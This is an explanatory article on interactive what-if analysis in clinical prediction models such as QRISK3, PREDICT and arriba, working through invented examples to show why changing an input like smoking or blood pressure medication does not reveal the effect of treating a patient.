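# Interactive what-if analysis for clinical prediction models

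## What a clinical prediction model computes when an input is changed

A clinical prediction model is a formula or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's probability of a health outcome from recorded characteristics such as age, blood pressure and smoking status. Some of the best known predict cardiovascular disease. *Using clinical prediction models to personalise lifestyle interventions for cardiovascular disease prevention* (Bruninx, Scheenstra and colleagues, 2021) lists several that clinical guidelines endorse, including SCORE in Europe, the pooled cohort equations in the United States and QRISK in the United Kingdom. The output is usually an absolute risk, which is the probability that the outcome occurs within a stated period, such as 12% in ten years.

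Many clinical prediction models run as web calculators that let users change the inputs after the result appears. A doctor can change "smoker" to "non-smoker" and see the predicted risk fall. This is called what-if analysis, which means changing one or more inputs to a model and comparing the new prediction with the original. The altered set of values is the edited patient. The software only reruns the same model on these values, so the fall in predicted risk is not necessarily the benefit of giving up smoking.

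### How a model is fitted and tested

The numbers in QRISK3, the 2017 version of the British model, come from the records of 7.89 million patients at 981 English general practices (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017, *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*). None of the patients had cardiovascular disease or took statins at the start. During follow-up, 363,565 of them developed heart disease or had an ischaemic stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke").

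The team then fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, the standard tool for data on the time until an event. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs among people who have not yet had it. A Cox model has a baseline hazard that can rise and fall over time, and each characteristic multiplies that baseline by a constant factor, the hazard ratio. The fitting procedure compares each patient who falls ill with everyone still well and under observation at that moment, and chooses the hazard ratios that make the observed sequence of cases most probable. For men in QRISK3, the hazard ratios relative to non-smokers are 1.21 for former smokers, 1.74 for light smokers and 2.21 for heavy smokers.

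A clinical prediction model can include predictors that do not cause the outcome. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) advise developers to prioritize predictors with a proven or suspected causal role, because these may work better in new settings, but add that a strong predictor without such a role can still improve the model.

Developers judge the result on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the model's ability to give higher risks to patients who have the outcome than to those who do not. A common measure is the C statistic, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In 328 practices that the team had kept aside, QRISK3 reached 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and how often outcomes occur. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment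 choice* explains that among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should have the event. QRISK3 predicted average ten-year risks of 4.7% for women and 6.4% for men, while the observed risks were 5.8% and 7.5%. The team considered this good calibration because predicted and observed risks were close across the range.

What-if displays depend heavily on calibration. A model that doubled everyone's predicted risk would still rank patients in the same order, but it would also double the apparent gain from every edit. According to *Calibration*, systematic reviews have found that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination. Both checks use patients as they were, so a good score on either is no evidence about what happens to someone who moves from one group to another.

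### The formula, before and after an edit

Hazard ratios alone cannot produce an absolute risk. Royston and Altman (2013), in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, point out that they give only relative differences between patients, and that published papers almost never report the missing ingredient. That ingredient is the baseline survival, S0(t): the probability that a reference patient remains free of the event up to time t. With it, the calculation is

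risk = 1 − S0(t)^exp(β1x1 + β2x2 + … + βnxn)

Each x is an input, and each β is its coefficient, the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. The weighted sum measures how far this patient differs from the reference patient. Its exponential is a multiplier on the hazard, and raising S0(t) to that power gives the patient's chance of staying event-free up to time t. *A Donor Quality Index for liver transplantation* applies the same formula to death or graft loss at three, six and twelve months.

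Editing an input changes one x. The coefficients and the baseline survival keep their values from the original fit, which is why *Dynamic risk prediction for diabetes using biomarker change measurements* calls this kind of model "static". The software recalculates the sum and displays the result without using any new data about the patient.

Here is an invented example. A smoker has a ten-year risk of 18%, so the chance of staying event-free is 0.82. The model's hazard ratio for smoking is 1.8, and the coefficient is therefore ln 1.8, or about 0.588. Switching the field to "non-smoker" takes 0.588 off the sum, which divides the multiplier by 1.8. The new risk is

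1 − 0.82^(1/1.8) = 1 − 0.896 = 10.4%

This calculation doesn't require the patient's age or cholesterol, because the 0.82 already accounts for them. The risk has dropped by 7.6 percentage points, or by a factor of about 1.7. The factor is not 1.8 because a hazard ratio multiplies a rate, not a ten-year probability. The same edit changes the risk by very different amounts for different patients. It would lower a 5% risk to 2.8% and a 40% risk to 24.7%.

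Real models can be more complicated. In QRISK3 the hazard ratio for smoking varies with age, so changing a smoker to a non-smoker divides the hazard by a different number at different ages. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees and has no hazard ratio to divide by. A small change to an input may not change its prediction until the value crosses a threshold in one of the trees. In each case, the tool applies the same model to the new input.

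A model also recalculates the risk when the edited input is something no patient could change. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues show a screenshot of the QRISK3 calculator for a 44-year-old heavy smoker with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), erectile dysfunction and variable blood pressure readings, whose calculated risk is 22.5%. In a second screenshot, with both conditions absent and the variability set to zero, the risk is 7.5%.

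### Forward edits and goal seeking

In the analyses described so far, the user chooses an edit and the software computes the risk. The user can also name a target risk and have an algorithm search for edits that reach it.

*PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes both forms as part of a general grammar of what-if analysis. It breaks down the what-if features in 134 papers on data visualisation and human-computer interaction, and pairs each user action with the system's response. In the forward form, which made up about 49% of the workflows, the user changes an input and the system reruns the model. In one example, users change physical activity, body mass index and blood sugar to see a predicted risk of diabetes, while age and gender stay locked. In goal seeking, which made up about 17%, the user sets an objective and perhaps some limits, and the system optimises for the objective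 within any limits set. These shares describe research prototypes from many fields, so they are a poor guide to what hospitals use.

Some health tools let users start from either a changed input or a desired outcome. The simulator in *Operationalizing Longitudinal Causal Discovery Under Real-World Workflow Constraints* (2026), which uses annual health-screening records, lets a user change a value this year and see the expected effect on another measure one or two visits later. The user can also enter a desired future value and see what this year's value would have to be, but only where a unique or stable solution exists.

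The invented smoker shows why goal seeking needs limits. Suppose the target is a 10% risk, the level at which Hippisley-Cox and colleagues, following national guidance in England, classed patients as high risk. Changing the smoking field alone leaves the patient just above the target. If the model also has a hazard ratio of 1.14 for each 20 mm Hg of systolic blood pressure, roughly the QRISK3 value, then also lowering the pressure by 7 mm Hg reaches the target. An algorithm that could edit only blood pressure would have to lower it by about 97 mm Hg. A patient who starts at 150 mm Hg would then be at 53, which meets the target but would be a medical emergency. Later sections cover the search algorithms and the problem of impossible patients.

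### Three questions behind one edit

A user may change the smoking field to see how much smoking affects the model's prediction and whether the risk moves in a sensible direction. Re-evaluating the model answers both questions completely, because they are about the model's behaviour. It can also expose gaps in the model. In *Smoking cessation and the risk of cardiovascular disease outcomes*, Mallaina, Lionis and colleagues (2013) recalculated the risks of 1,439 smokers from general practices in Greece, Italy and the Netherlands as if they were non-smokers, with everything else the same. One of the models, a Framingham equation for repeat coronary events, has no smoking input for men, so changing a man's smoking status would leave the prediction the same whether or not smoking affects his actual risk.

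Or the user may suspect that the record is wrong, perhaps because someone ticked "smoker" for a patient who has never smoked. Re-evaluation handles this case directly too. The model compares different groups of people, and this patient belongs with the non-smokers, so the invented patient's predicted risk should have been 10.4% from the start. Correcting a measured value requires more caution. Efthimiou and colleagues warn that calibration may suffer when systematic errors in the development data differ from those in practice. A careful new blood pressure reading may therefore suit the formula less well than a hurried one, if the formula was developed from hurried readings.

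In a consultation, the question that matters most is usually what will happen if this patient stops smoking. Clinicians want displays to answer such questions. A participant quoted in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) imagined adjusting drugs and doses for a patient with hypertension "to see how these changes affect the patient's blood pressure." But the 10.4% comes from other people, who did not smoke. Reading it as this smoker's risk after quitting assumes that the 1.8 reflects smoking itself and not other differences between smokers and non-smokers (confounding). It also assumes that quitting leaves the other inputs unchanged, or that any change in them needs no separate accounting (mediation), and that the patient does not start smoking again. *Assessment of absolute risk of life-threatening cardiac events in long QT syndrome*, which uses the same kind of formula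 for an inherited heart-rhythm disorder, states that its five-year predictions assume the patient's characteristics stay fixed throughout, with one exception for age.

The edited risk also depends on which category is chosen. Someone who quits becomes a former smoker, which is a separate option in QRISK3. If the invented model gave former smokers a hazard ratio of 1.2, the edited risk would be 1 − 0.82^(1.2/1.8), or 12.4%, two percentage points higher than for a non-smoker. That figure would still describe people who quit at various times and for their own reasons.

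In QRISK3, corticosteroid use has a hazard ratio of 1.82 for women, slightly above the 1.76 for light smoking. Changing the steroid input from yes to no therefore lowers a woman's predicted risk about as much as changing her smoking status from light smoker to non-smoker. A doctor who stopped the drug because of this drop would be overlooking the illness it treats, which may account for part of the hazard ratio.

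Mallaina and colleagues, whose lead author worked at the drug company Pfizer, interpreted the differences between their original and recalculated risks as the risk attributable to smoking. Average ten-year risk fell from 4.0% to 2.0% on SCORE, which predicts cardiovascular death, from 21.2% to 16.0% on a Framingham equation for cardiovascular disease, and from 10.3% to 6.2% on the Italian CUORE model. Their survey was cross-sectional and did not follow anyone who quit. Smoking does cause heart disease, so the direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain because the differences come from applying the models' own smoking coefficients to a new set of patients.

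Bruninx and colleagues conclude that predicting the effect of a hypothetical intervention must be based on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen under different actions. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for machine learning, that a change has to pass through a graph of causes, with the prediction at one step feeding the next, before it reaches the outcome. A simpler remedy is to apply a published relative risk to the model's estimate, as did four of the 32 lifestyle programmes that Bruninx and colleagues reviewed. One of the four used a risk reduction of about 35% for quitting smoking, which would put the invented smoker's risk at 11.7%.

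The same review gives a reason not to treat a lower score as a health gain in itself. The programmes' most common primary outcome was the model's own estimate, which improved significantly in four of the eight comparisons with a control group. Only one programme, a Danish trial with 59,616 participants, used actual heart disease as its primary outcome, and it found no significant difference after ten years. The programmes varied too much for these results to contradict each other directly.

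### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has two meanings, which often obscures the difference between what a model predicts and what would happen to a patient. In machine learning, a counterfactual explanation is a small change to the inputs that would give a different prediction. In causal inference, a counterfactual is the unobserved outcome that the same person would have had under another treatment. Gathani and colleagues note both uses and classify both as goal seeking, since each involves looking for inputs that lead to a different result. That is reasonable for designing software, but it groups a property of the model's formula with an event in a patient's life.

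For the invented smoker, the counterfactual explanation is that the model would predict 10.4% for a non-smoker with the same other inputs. Anyone with the formula can check this. The counterfactual outcome is whether this person would have had a heart attack within ten years had they quit today, which no one can observe if they keep smoking.

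## How existing tools let users change risk factors

Hingorani and Vallance (1999), in *A simple computer program for guiding management of cardiovascular risk factors*, described an early what-if program. It was an Excel workbook that calculated a patient's ten-year risks of coronary heart disease and stroke, using equations from the Framingham study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. They checked the program against randomised trials, which can measure the average effect of a treatment on a group but not the counterfactual outcome of any one patient.

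In Hingorani and Vallance's tool, the doctor entered standard risk factors such as age, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol. The screen showed the patient's risks next to those of a non-smoker of the same age and sex with average blood pressure and cholesterol. The doctor could then edit the risk factors that treatment or behaviour can change and see the new risks. One example patient, a 69-year-old male smoker with a blood pressure of 170/90 mm Hg and high cholesterol, had a 45% risk of coronary heart disease and an 18% risk of stroke. Hingorani and Vallance listed several ways to lower these risks, with the cost of each.

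Printed charts of the time were too coarse to show the effect of small changes in a risk factor. The Sheffield tables, which helped doctors decide who should get a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug), recorded high blood pressure only as present or absent. A fall of 10 mm Hg did not change the result unless it moved the patient out of the high blood pressure category.

### The comparison with statin trials

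When a user lowers the cholesterol value, the program treats the patient's risk as that of an otherwise identical person who had the lower level to begin with. Hingorani and Vallance tested this assumption on WOSCOPS, a Scottish trial of the statin pravastatin in middle-aged men with high cholesterol but no symptoms of heart disease. They entered the trial's average participant as if he were a single patient. Because 44% of the placebo group smoked, but a single patient either smokes or does not, they ran the calculation once for a smoker and once for a non-smoker. The event rates in the placebo group fell between the two predictions. This was a loose test if the Framingham equations predict risks for smokers and non-smokers that are as far apart as those from QRISK3.

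They then entered the average changes that pravastatin had produced: a 20% fall in total cholesterol and a 5% rise in HDL cholesterol, the type linked to lower risk. For every end point they considered, the predicted relative and absolute reductions were similar to the trial's and well inside its confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide. *The importance of LDL-C lowering in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease prevention*, a later review, reports that WOSCOPS found a 31% relative reduction in non-fatal heart attacks and coronary deaths, or 2.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction was 17% to 43%, so predictions of 20% and 40% would both have fallen inside it.

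The program did worse on 4S and CARE, two statin trials in people who already had heart disease. It predicted about half their actual baseline risk and overestimated the relative benefit of treatment. Errors like these can offset each other in the predicted absolute benefit. In CARE, 13.2% of patients on placebo and 10.2% on pravastatin had a coronary death or non-fatal heart attack over five years. A program that halved the baseline risk and doubled the relative reduction would still predict a difference of about three percentage points.

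Because WOSCOPS assigned men to pravastatin or placebo at random, the match is evidence that a cholesterol edit can approximate the effect of a statin, at least for men like these over about five years. It is not evidence about edits to smoking or blood pressure. Hingorani and Vallance suspected that the program overestimated how much lower blood pressure would reduce coronary heart disease, and that it possibly underestimated the benefit of statins. For their comparison, they entered the cholesterol change that the trial had measured, whereas a doctor has to guess how far the drug will lower a particular patient's cholesterol.

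### Lifetime risk and heart age

Younger people usually have a low ten-year risk, so changing their risk factors can lower it by only a small amount. If a young smoker's risk is 1%, dividing the hazard by 1.8 reduces it to about 0.6%. In 2014 a group of British medical societies launched JBS3, a calculator that focuses on lifetime risk instead. Gidlow, Ellis and colleagues describe its functions in *Cardiovascular disease risk communication in NHS Health Checks* (2021). Users can change smoking status, blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors to see how intervention might reduce the risk. JBS3 can plot a survival curve, which shows the chance of remaining free of heart attack and stroke at each age. It also displays the age the person can expect, on average, to reach without either event, which some practitioners in the study mistook for life expectancy.

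JBS3 also calculates a heart age. This is the age of someone of the same sex and ethnic group who has the same risk of an event in the coming year, but whose other risk factors are all optimal. A 50-year-old smoker might have a heart age of 60, and changing the smoking field would lower it.

Heart age is easy to understand, but it can hide how much a patient stands to gain. Suppose the yearly risk of people with optimal values doubles every ten years. Dividing the hazard by 1.8 then takes about eight and a half years off anyone's heart age. In the examples from the previous section, the same edit lowered one patient's ten-year risk from 5% to 2.8% and another's from 40% to 24.7%. Both patients' heart ages would fall by the same amount, although the second patient's absolute risk fell about seven times as much.

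The QRISK3-lifetime calculator (QRISK, 2023) provides a preset comparison between a person's lifetime risk of cardiovascular disease and their risk with good control of smoking, body mass index, systolic blood pressure and the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol. The QRISK3 team developed it in 2018 and put it online in 2023 at the request of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England.

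Lifetime models must predict risk further ahead than any study has followed its patients. NICE's *Evidence review for CVD risk assessment tools* (2023) notes that QRISK-lifetime uses age as the time scale rather than as a predictor. The model therefore estimates a 35-year-old's risk beyond age 75 from people who were that old during the study. The lower of the two risks applies only if the patient keeps all four factors under control for decades. The version in NICE's review dates from 2010 and has no inputs for migraine, corticosteroids or severe mental illness, so evidence about its accuracy may not apply to the newer calculator.

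NICE's current guideline, *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), advises clinicians to consider using a lifetime risk tool, such as QRISK3-lifetime, to inform discussions and motivate lifestyle changes, particularly with people whose ten-year risk is below 10% and people under 40 who have risk factors. The committee did not support using lifetime tools to decide who needs a statin, because it could not reliably assess their accuracy. It also warned that they do not predict how much medicines reduce risk, and so may underestimate the continuing benefit of cholesterol-lowering drugs.

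According to another recommendation in the NICE guideline, cardiovascular risk tools may underestimate risk in people who have recently stopped smoking or who already take medicines for their risk factors. This is relevant to almost every what-if tool for heart disease, because a doctor who unticks "smoker" or lowers the blood pressure to its expected level on treatment is usually trying to describe such a person.

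The ten-year QRISK3 calculator is also online, but QRISK describes it as a demonstrator and tells health professionals not to use it for direct patient care. They are told to use a clinical system accredited in their own country instead. The calculator is valid only for people who have no cardiovascular disease and do not take statins. Even after a user changes a risk factor, the result is still what the site calls "the average risk of people with the same risk factors". According to *Update information* (2023), NICE's running list of changes to the guideline, NICE removed its reference to the online version in October 2025 because of the restriction on direct patient care. It still recommends QRISK3.

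### Choosing an intervention instead of a value

Germany's arriba software lets a doctor select interventions as well as enter risk factors. Diener, Celemín-Heinrich and colleagues, two of whom chair the non-profit company that provides arriba, call it the country's most popular tool of this kind in *In-vivo-validation of a cardiovascular risk prediction tool* (2013). The doctor enters age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking status, family history and, for people with diabetes, how well they control their blood sugar. The software calculates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular events and shows how much drugs and behaviour changes, alone or combined, would reduce the absolute risk.

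The baseline risk comes from a Framingham equation, which tends to overestimate risk in other populations. The developers corrected for this in Germany by multiplying the risk by a constant. If that constant were 0.7, for example, the smoker from the previous section would start at 12.6% instead of 18%, and changing the smoking field would lower the risk by 5.3 percentage points instead of 7.6.

Local data for this correction are not always available. *Reduction of cardiovascular risk factors among young men with hypertension* reports that when researchers translated arriba for an Estonian trial, they kept the original program's European data because Estonia had no suitable figures.

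A tool that adds the effect of a drug also needs a baseline for people who do not take it. Many patients start treatment after a doctor finds that their risk is high, which lowers the event rates in the data. Diener and colleagues planned to refit arriba's equation on patients whose doctors had used the software, adjusting for drugs the patients took during follow-up. Their stated aim was to simulate an untreated group.

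### Interfaces for machine-learning models

In heart disease prevention, most edits represent something the patient might do. Many machine-learning systems in hospitals help with diagnosis, where an edit often has another purpose. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* reviews 43 papers, of which 29 dealt with clinical diagnosis and only eight with treatment planning. It identifies 12 recurring designs in these interfaces, including what-if analysis, for which it cites seven systems.

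The review's main example is SepsisLab, a system by Zhang and colleagues that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians choose a type of laboratory test, set its value and see how the predicted risk and the model's confidence change. This can help them decide, before a result arrives, whether they need it. They may not need to wait if every plausible value leaves the risk high, but the test is worth having if the risk depends heavily on the value. They can draw either conclusion without assuming anything about what would happen if a drug changed the value.

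The same control misleads users who treat the new value as a treatment result, or who change one measurement without adjusting others that change with it. The review gives the example of blood pressure and heart rate, which often rise together, so changing only one may produce an inaccurate prediction.

A single edit also shows the model's prediction for only one new value. In a workshop the reviewers held with 14 interface designers, one participant combined what-if analysis with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes across the range of an input. A clinician could use the plot to find where the prediction changes quickly and then test particular values for the patient.

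Some models respond to edits less abruptly than the decision trees in the previous section. In *Assisting clinical diagnosis with interpretable fuzzy probabilistic modelling*, Capitoli, Nobile and colleagues (2025) describe an interactive tool they built to classify thyroid nodules as benign or malignant and to predict whether chronic kidney disease will reach its final stage within two years. Their model is a probability tree, which divides patients by one characteristic after another and multiplies the probabilities along each path. The model is "fuzzy", meaning a patient can belong partly to two categories.

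For example, suppose a nodule counts as 70% "large" and 30% "small", and the probability of cancer is 60% for large nodules and 20% for small ones. The weighted probability is 48%. If the user edits the size so that the nodule counts as 60% large, the probability falls to 44%. An ordinary tree would show either no change or a sudden drop to 20%.

If no path in the tree matches all the patient's characteristics, the algorithm looks for the largest set of them that does match and predicts from similar cases. If a clinician's edit creates a combination that no path matches, the new probability may therefore not reflect everything the clinician entered.

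### Sliders, targets and switches

The controls in these tools are mainly sliders or fields that accept any value, preset targets, and switches that turn a treatment on. If the invented smoker with an 18% risk also has a systolic blood pressure of 160 mm Hg, dragging a slider to 120 lowers the risk to 14.2%, using the hazard ratio of 1.14 per 20 mm Hg from the previous section. But if the available drug lowers pressure by only 10 mm Hg, the same formula gives 17.0%. Hingorani and Vallance's program, JBS3 and SepsisLab all let the user choose the value, and the user can easily pick one that treatment will not achieve.

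A preset target avoids absurd values if the developers chose it sensibly. If the target is a non-smoker with a blood pressure of 120, the invented patient's risk falls by 9.9 percentage points to 8.1%. The display does not show how much of this comes from each change, so a patient who hopes to manage only one may expect too much from it. Calculating the changes separately does not divide the total between them either, because quitting alone lowers the risk by 7.6 points and the lower pressure alone by 3.8, which add up to 11.4. For someone who already meets every target, QRISK3-lifetime would show little or no room for improvement, even if a statin would lower that person's risk.

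A treatment switch represents something the patient can actually do, but the software needs an estimate of the treatment's effect. This can be a relative risk from trials, as in the American Million Hearts method, described in a later section. If a drug multiplies risk by 0.75, it lowers an 18% risk to 13.5%, and adding a second drug with the same effect would lower it to 10.1%. The last figure assumes that the two effects multiply, which separate trials of each drug cannot confirm. Users may also forget that a trial's average effect includes people who stopped taking their tablets, or overlook side effects that the display omits.

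Some inputs that seem to simulate starting a treatment only record whether the patient is already on it. The QRISK3 form, for example, has a field labelled "On blood pressure treatment?" Changing the answer from no to yes raises the predicted risk without changing the blood pressure entered, because people who need these drugs tend to be at higher risk than untreated people with the same reading. A doctor who used the field to preview the effect of prescribing the drug would wrongly conclude that it was harmful.

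## Why changing an input does not show the effect of treating the patient

PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk developed from the records of more than 400,000 primary care patients in New Zealand, also has an input for blood pressure medication. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes this medication, and has a systolic pressure of 120 mm Hg and a total-to-HDL cholesterol ratio of 3.5. Her predicted risk was 15%, and it fell to 11% when they changed only the medication input to "no".

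The lower figure is no reason for her to stop taking the tablets. It comes from people who were not on the medication and who probably differed from her in ways the model does not record. Van Geloven and colleagues attribute such misreadings to "causal blind spots", which can arise when developers include a treatment as an input, use data only from people who did or did not receive it, or ignore the treatment.

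### How a coefficient can predict well and still mislead

People who take blood pressure drugs often have health problems that PREDICT leaves out, such as an earlier diagnosis of hypertension. Doctors prescribe the drugs because of that diagnosis, and people who have it are also at higher risk of heart disease. The diagnosis is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both a treatment and the outcome and so distorts the link between them. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication when the confounder is the reason for prescribing the drug.

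An invented example gives figures close to those from PREDICT. In it, 1,000 people have the same values for every input except the drug. Half have a hypertension diagnosis that the model does not record. Without the drug, the five-year risk is 20% for people with the diagnosis and 10% for the others. The drug lowers everyone's risk by a fifth, and doctors prescribe it mostly to people with the diagnosis.

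| | People on the drug | Their risk | People not on the drug | Their risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension diagnosis | 450 | 16% | 50 | 20% |
| No diagnosis | 50 | 8% | 450 | 10% |
| Everyone | 500 | 15.2% | 500 | 11.0% |

The drug helps both groups, but a model without the diagnosis as an input can only compare everyone on the drug with everyone off it, so its coefficient makes the drug look harmful. The model's predictions are still perfectly calibrated, because 15.2% of the people on the drug and 11.0% of the others do have the event. Including the drug as an input even improves discrimination, because drug use is partly a proxy for the missing diagnosis. But if the 500 people on the drug all stopped, their risk would rise to 19%, while the model would predict a fall to 11%.

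Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022) write in *From algorithms to action* that many published cancer models may cause harm when doctors use them to choose treatments, even though the models were accurate in validation studies.

In the version of QRISK3 that includes blood pressure variability, the blood pressure treatment field has a hazard ratio of 1.66 for women and 1.68 for men. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues defined the field as a diagnosis of hypertension together with at least one drug for it, so changing the answer to "no" removes the diagnosis as well as the drug.

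Fitting the model only to untreated people does not solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a version of PREDICT fitted this way would again give the 75-year-old woman a risk of about 11%, probably because the untreated people were relatively healthy. Fitting a model only to treated people causes a similar problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 included only patients already on the machine, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help decide which new patients should receive it.

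### Colliders and the weight of heart patients

Several models developed from patients with heart conditions predict lower mortality for those with obesity. Increasing the body mass index (BMI) entered in such a model can therefore lower the predicted risk. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that this pattern may result from how patients came to be included in the data.

Obesity can cause heart disease, but so can other factors, including genes. Heart disease is therefore a collider, a factor that two or more others influence. Among people who have it, its causes are associated even if they are unrelated in the general population. A heart patient without obesity is more likely than one with obesity to have one of the other causes, which may be more dangerous.

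Suppose a genetic defect affects 10% of people, whatever their weight. The chance of a heart condition is 2% for people with neither obesity nor the defect, 10% with obesity alone, 40% with the defect alone and 48% with both. Among heart patients, about 35% of those with obesity have the defect, compared with 69% of those without obesity. Suppose also that five-year mortality is 10% for heart patients with neither obesity nor the defect, and that the defect adds 20 percentage points and obesity adds three. Mortality is then 20.0% for heart patients with obesity and 23.8% for those without.

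A model with no input for the genetic defect would predict that losing weight raises a patient's risk by almost four points. In this example, losing weight would actually lower the risk by three points, because it does not give the patient the genes of people who were never obese.

### Mediators and smoking in the covid-19 pandemic

A mediator is a factor through which a treatment or exposure acts. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate the problem of adjusting for mediators with a study by Williamson and colleagues of covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million adults in England, using the OpenSAFELY platform. After adjustment for age and sex, current smokers had 1.14 times the hazard of death of people who had never smoked. In the full model, which also included many existing illnesses, the hazard ratio was 0.89. A calculator based on the full model would raise the predicted hazard by about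 12% when a user changed "current smoker" to "never smoked".

Smoking causes lung disease, and lung disease can make covid-19 more dangerous. Comparing smokers and non-smokers who have the same lung disease status leaves out the harm that smoking does by causing lung disease. Adding chronic respiratory disease to the model with age and sex lowered the hazard ratio for smoking from 1.14 to 0.98.

Lung disease may also be a collider here. People who have it but never smoked must have developed it for another reason. If that reason also makes covid-19 more deadly, smokers with lung disease will look safer than never-smokers who have it.

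Williamson and colleagues warned against treating their estimates as causal effects, but policymakers initially took the result as evidence that smoking was protective. France nearly excluded smokers from its policies for shielding vulnerable people. A later study combined observational data with genetic evidence, which is less open to confounding by people's circumstances, and found that smoking was highly likely to worsen covid-19 and increase the risk of death, according to Scimex's *Smoking increases your chance of severe COVID-19*.

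For a smoker who quits today, leaving the lung disease input unchanged is partly right, because existing damage may not heal. But doing so ignores any future lung disease that quitting would prevent. The smoking coefficient in the full model therefore measures neither the effect of quitting now nor the effect of never having smoked.

### Valid adjustment sets

A valid adjustment set is a group of measured characteristics that allows a fair comparison between treatments. Among people who match on all of them, the treated and untreated groups would have had the same risk if everyone had received the treatment, or if no one had. The set must control for confounding without including mediators or creating an association through a collider. In the invented blood pressure example, adding the hypertension diagnosis to the model's other inputs makes them a valid set.

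Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction under interventions*, sets out the conditions formally. Let A be the treatment a patient received, X the model's other inputs and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Y^a is the outcome the patient would have under treatment option a. The user of a what-if tool wants the average of Y^a for patients like this one, but the model estimates the average of Y among those who actually received option a. The two are equal if both steps in this line hold:

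E(Y^a | X) = E(Y^a | X, A = a) = E(Y | X, A = a)

The first step requires that, among patients with the same X, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare under option a. This condition, called conditional exchangeability, fails for the blood pressure drug because X omits the diagnosis. The second step requires consistency, meaning that the recorded outcome of people who received option a is the outcome that option a produces. This is doubtful for an input like BMI because people can lose weight through diet, surgery or cancer, and the consequences of a lower BMI differ by cause. Positivity is also necessary. Patients of every relevant kind must have some chance of receiving each option, or there will be no one to compare.

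A set of adjustment variables that is valid for one input may be wrong for another. Blood pressure is a mediator for a blood pressure drug, but it can be a confounder for a statin, because doctors consider it when they decide whom to treat. A model with twenty inputs adjusts each coefficient for the other nineteen, which is unlikely to be the right adjustment for every input. Epidemiologists call reading every coefficient as a causal effect the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table where papers often print the results. A what-if tool with a slider for every input encourages users to read each slider's effect as causal in the same way.

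### Moving one input while the others stay fixed

Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (*Treatment drop-in*, 2021) describe a user who enters a lower BMI into QRISK to estimate the benefit of a weight-loss programme. They call this "clearly wrong", but have anecdotal evidence that people do it and suspect it is widespread.

QRISK3 has separate inputs for BMI, systolic blood pressure, cholesterol ratio and diabetes. Lowering only the BMI compares the patient with a lighter person who has the same blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes status. Losing weight may also improve these measures, and changing only the BMI leaves out any benefit that comes through them.

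Suppose a man with an 18% ten-year risk loses enough weight to lower his systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg and his cholesterol ratio by 0.3. With hazard ratios of 1.14 per 20 mm Hg and 1.19 per unit of the ratio, close to the QRISK3 values for men, these two changes alone would reduce his predicted risk to 16.7%. A user who edits only BMI would miss that reduction of 1.3 percentage points. The user could include it by editing all three inputs, but would need to know how much each measure will change, and all three coefficients would need to be close to causal effects.

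The same problem arises with the 75-year-old woman's blood pressure, which was 120 mm Hg while she was on medication and would probably rise if she stopped. If a user changes only the medication input, the inputs describe a woman whose pressure is 120 without medication. Even if PREDICT included every confounder, this change would leave out most of the drug's benefit to her.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

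Treatment can distort predictions even if the model has no input for it. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a project to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of death, so that doctors could treat them at home. The algorithm predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had given them effective intensive care. Sperrin and colleagues describe a policy of admitting these patients directly to the intensive care unit.

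In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed data on pneumonia patients collected at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of death, those with chronic lung disease had 18% lower odds, and those with a history of chest pain had more than 30% lower odds. The model was about as accurate as neural networks on the same data.

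In a what-if tool based on these data, adding asthma to a patient's record would lower the predicted risk. The prediction would be reasonable for a patient who received the same hospital care, but not for one sent home. All the patients in the data were in hospital, so positivity fails completely for the choice between hospital and home.

If doctors sent patients with asthma home because of the prediction, more of them would probably die than the model predicted, and someone might notice the error. A wrongly pessimistic prediction is harder to detect. If a model predicts a poor outcome for a group of patients, and doctors therefore decide not to treat them, the patients may do badly without treatment and the prediction will appear to have been right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that some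 models that harm patients in this way still have good discrimination after deployment.

### Treatment drop-in

Nobody in the QRISK3 study was taking statins at the start, but 696,387 patients (8.8%) began taking them before any cardiovascular diagnosis or the end of their follow-up. Epidemiologists call this treatment drop-in. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues kept following these patients after they started statins, so any events that the drugs prevented are missing from the count. QRISK3 therefore estimates risk under the prescribing habits of the time, not the risk without statins.

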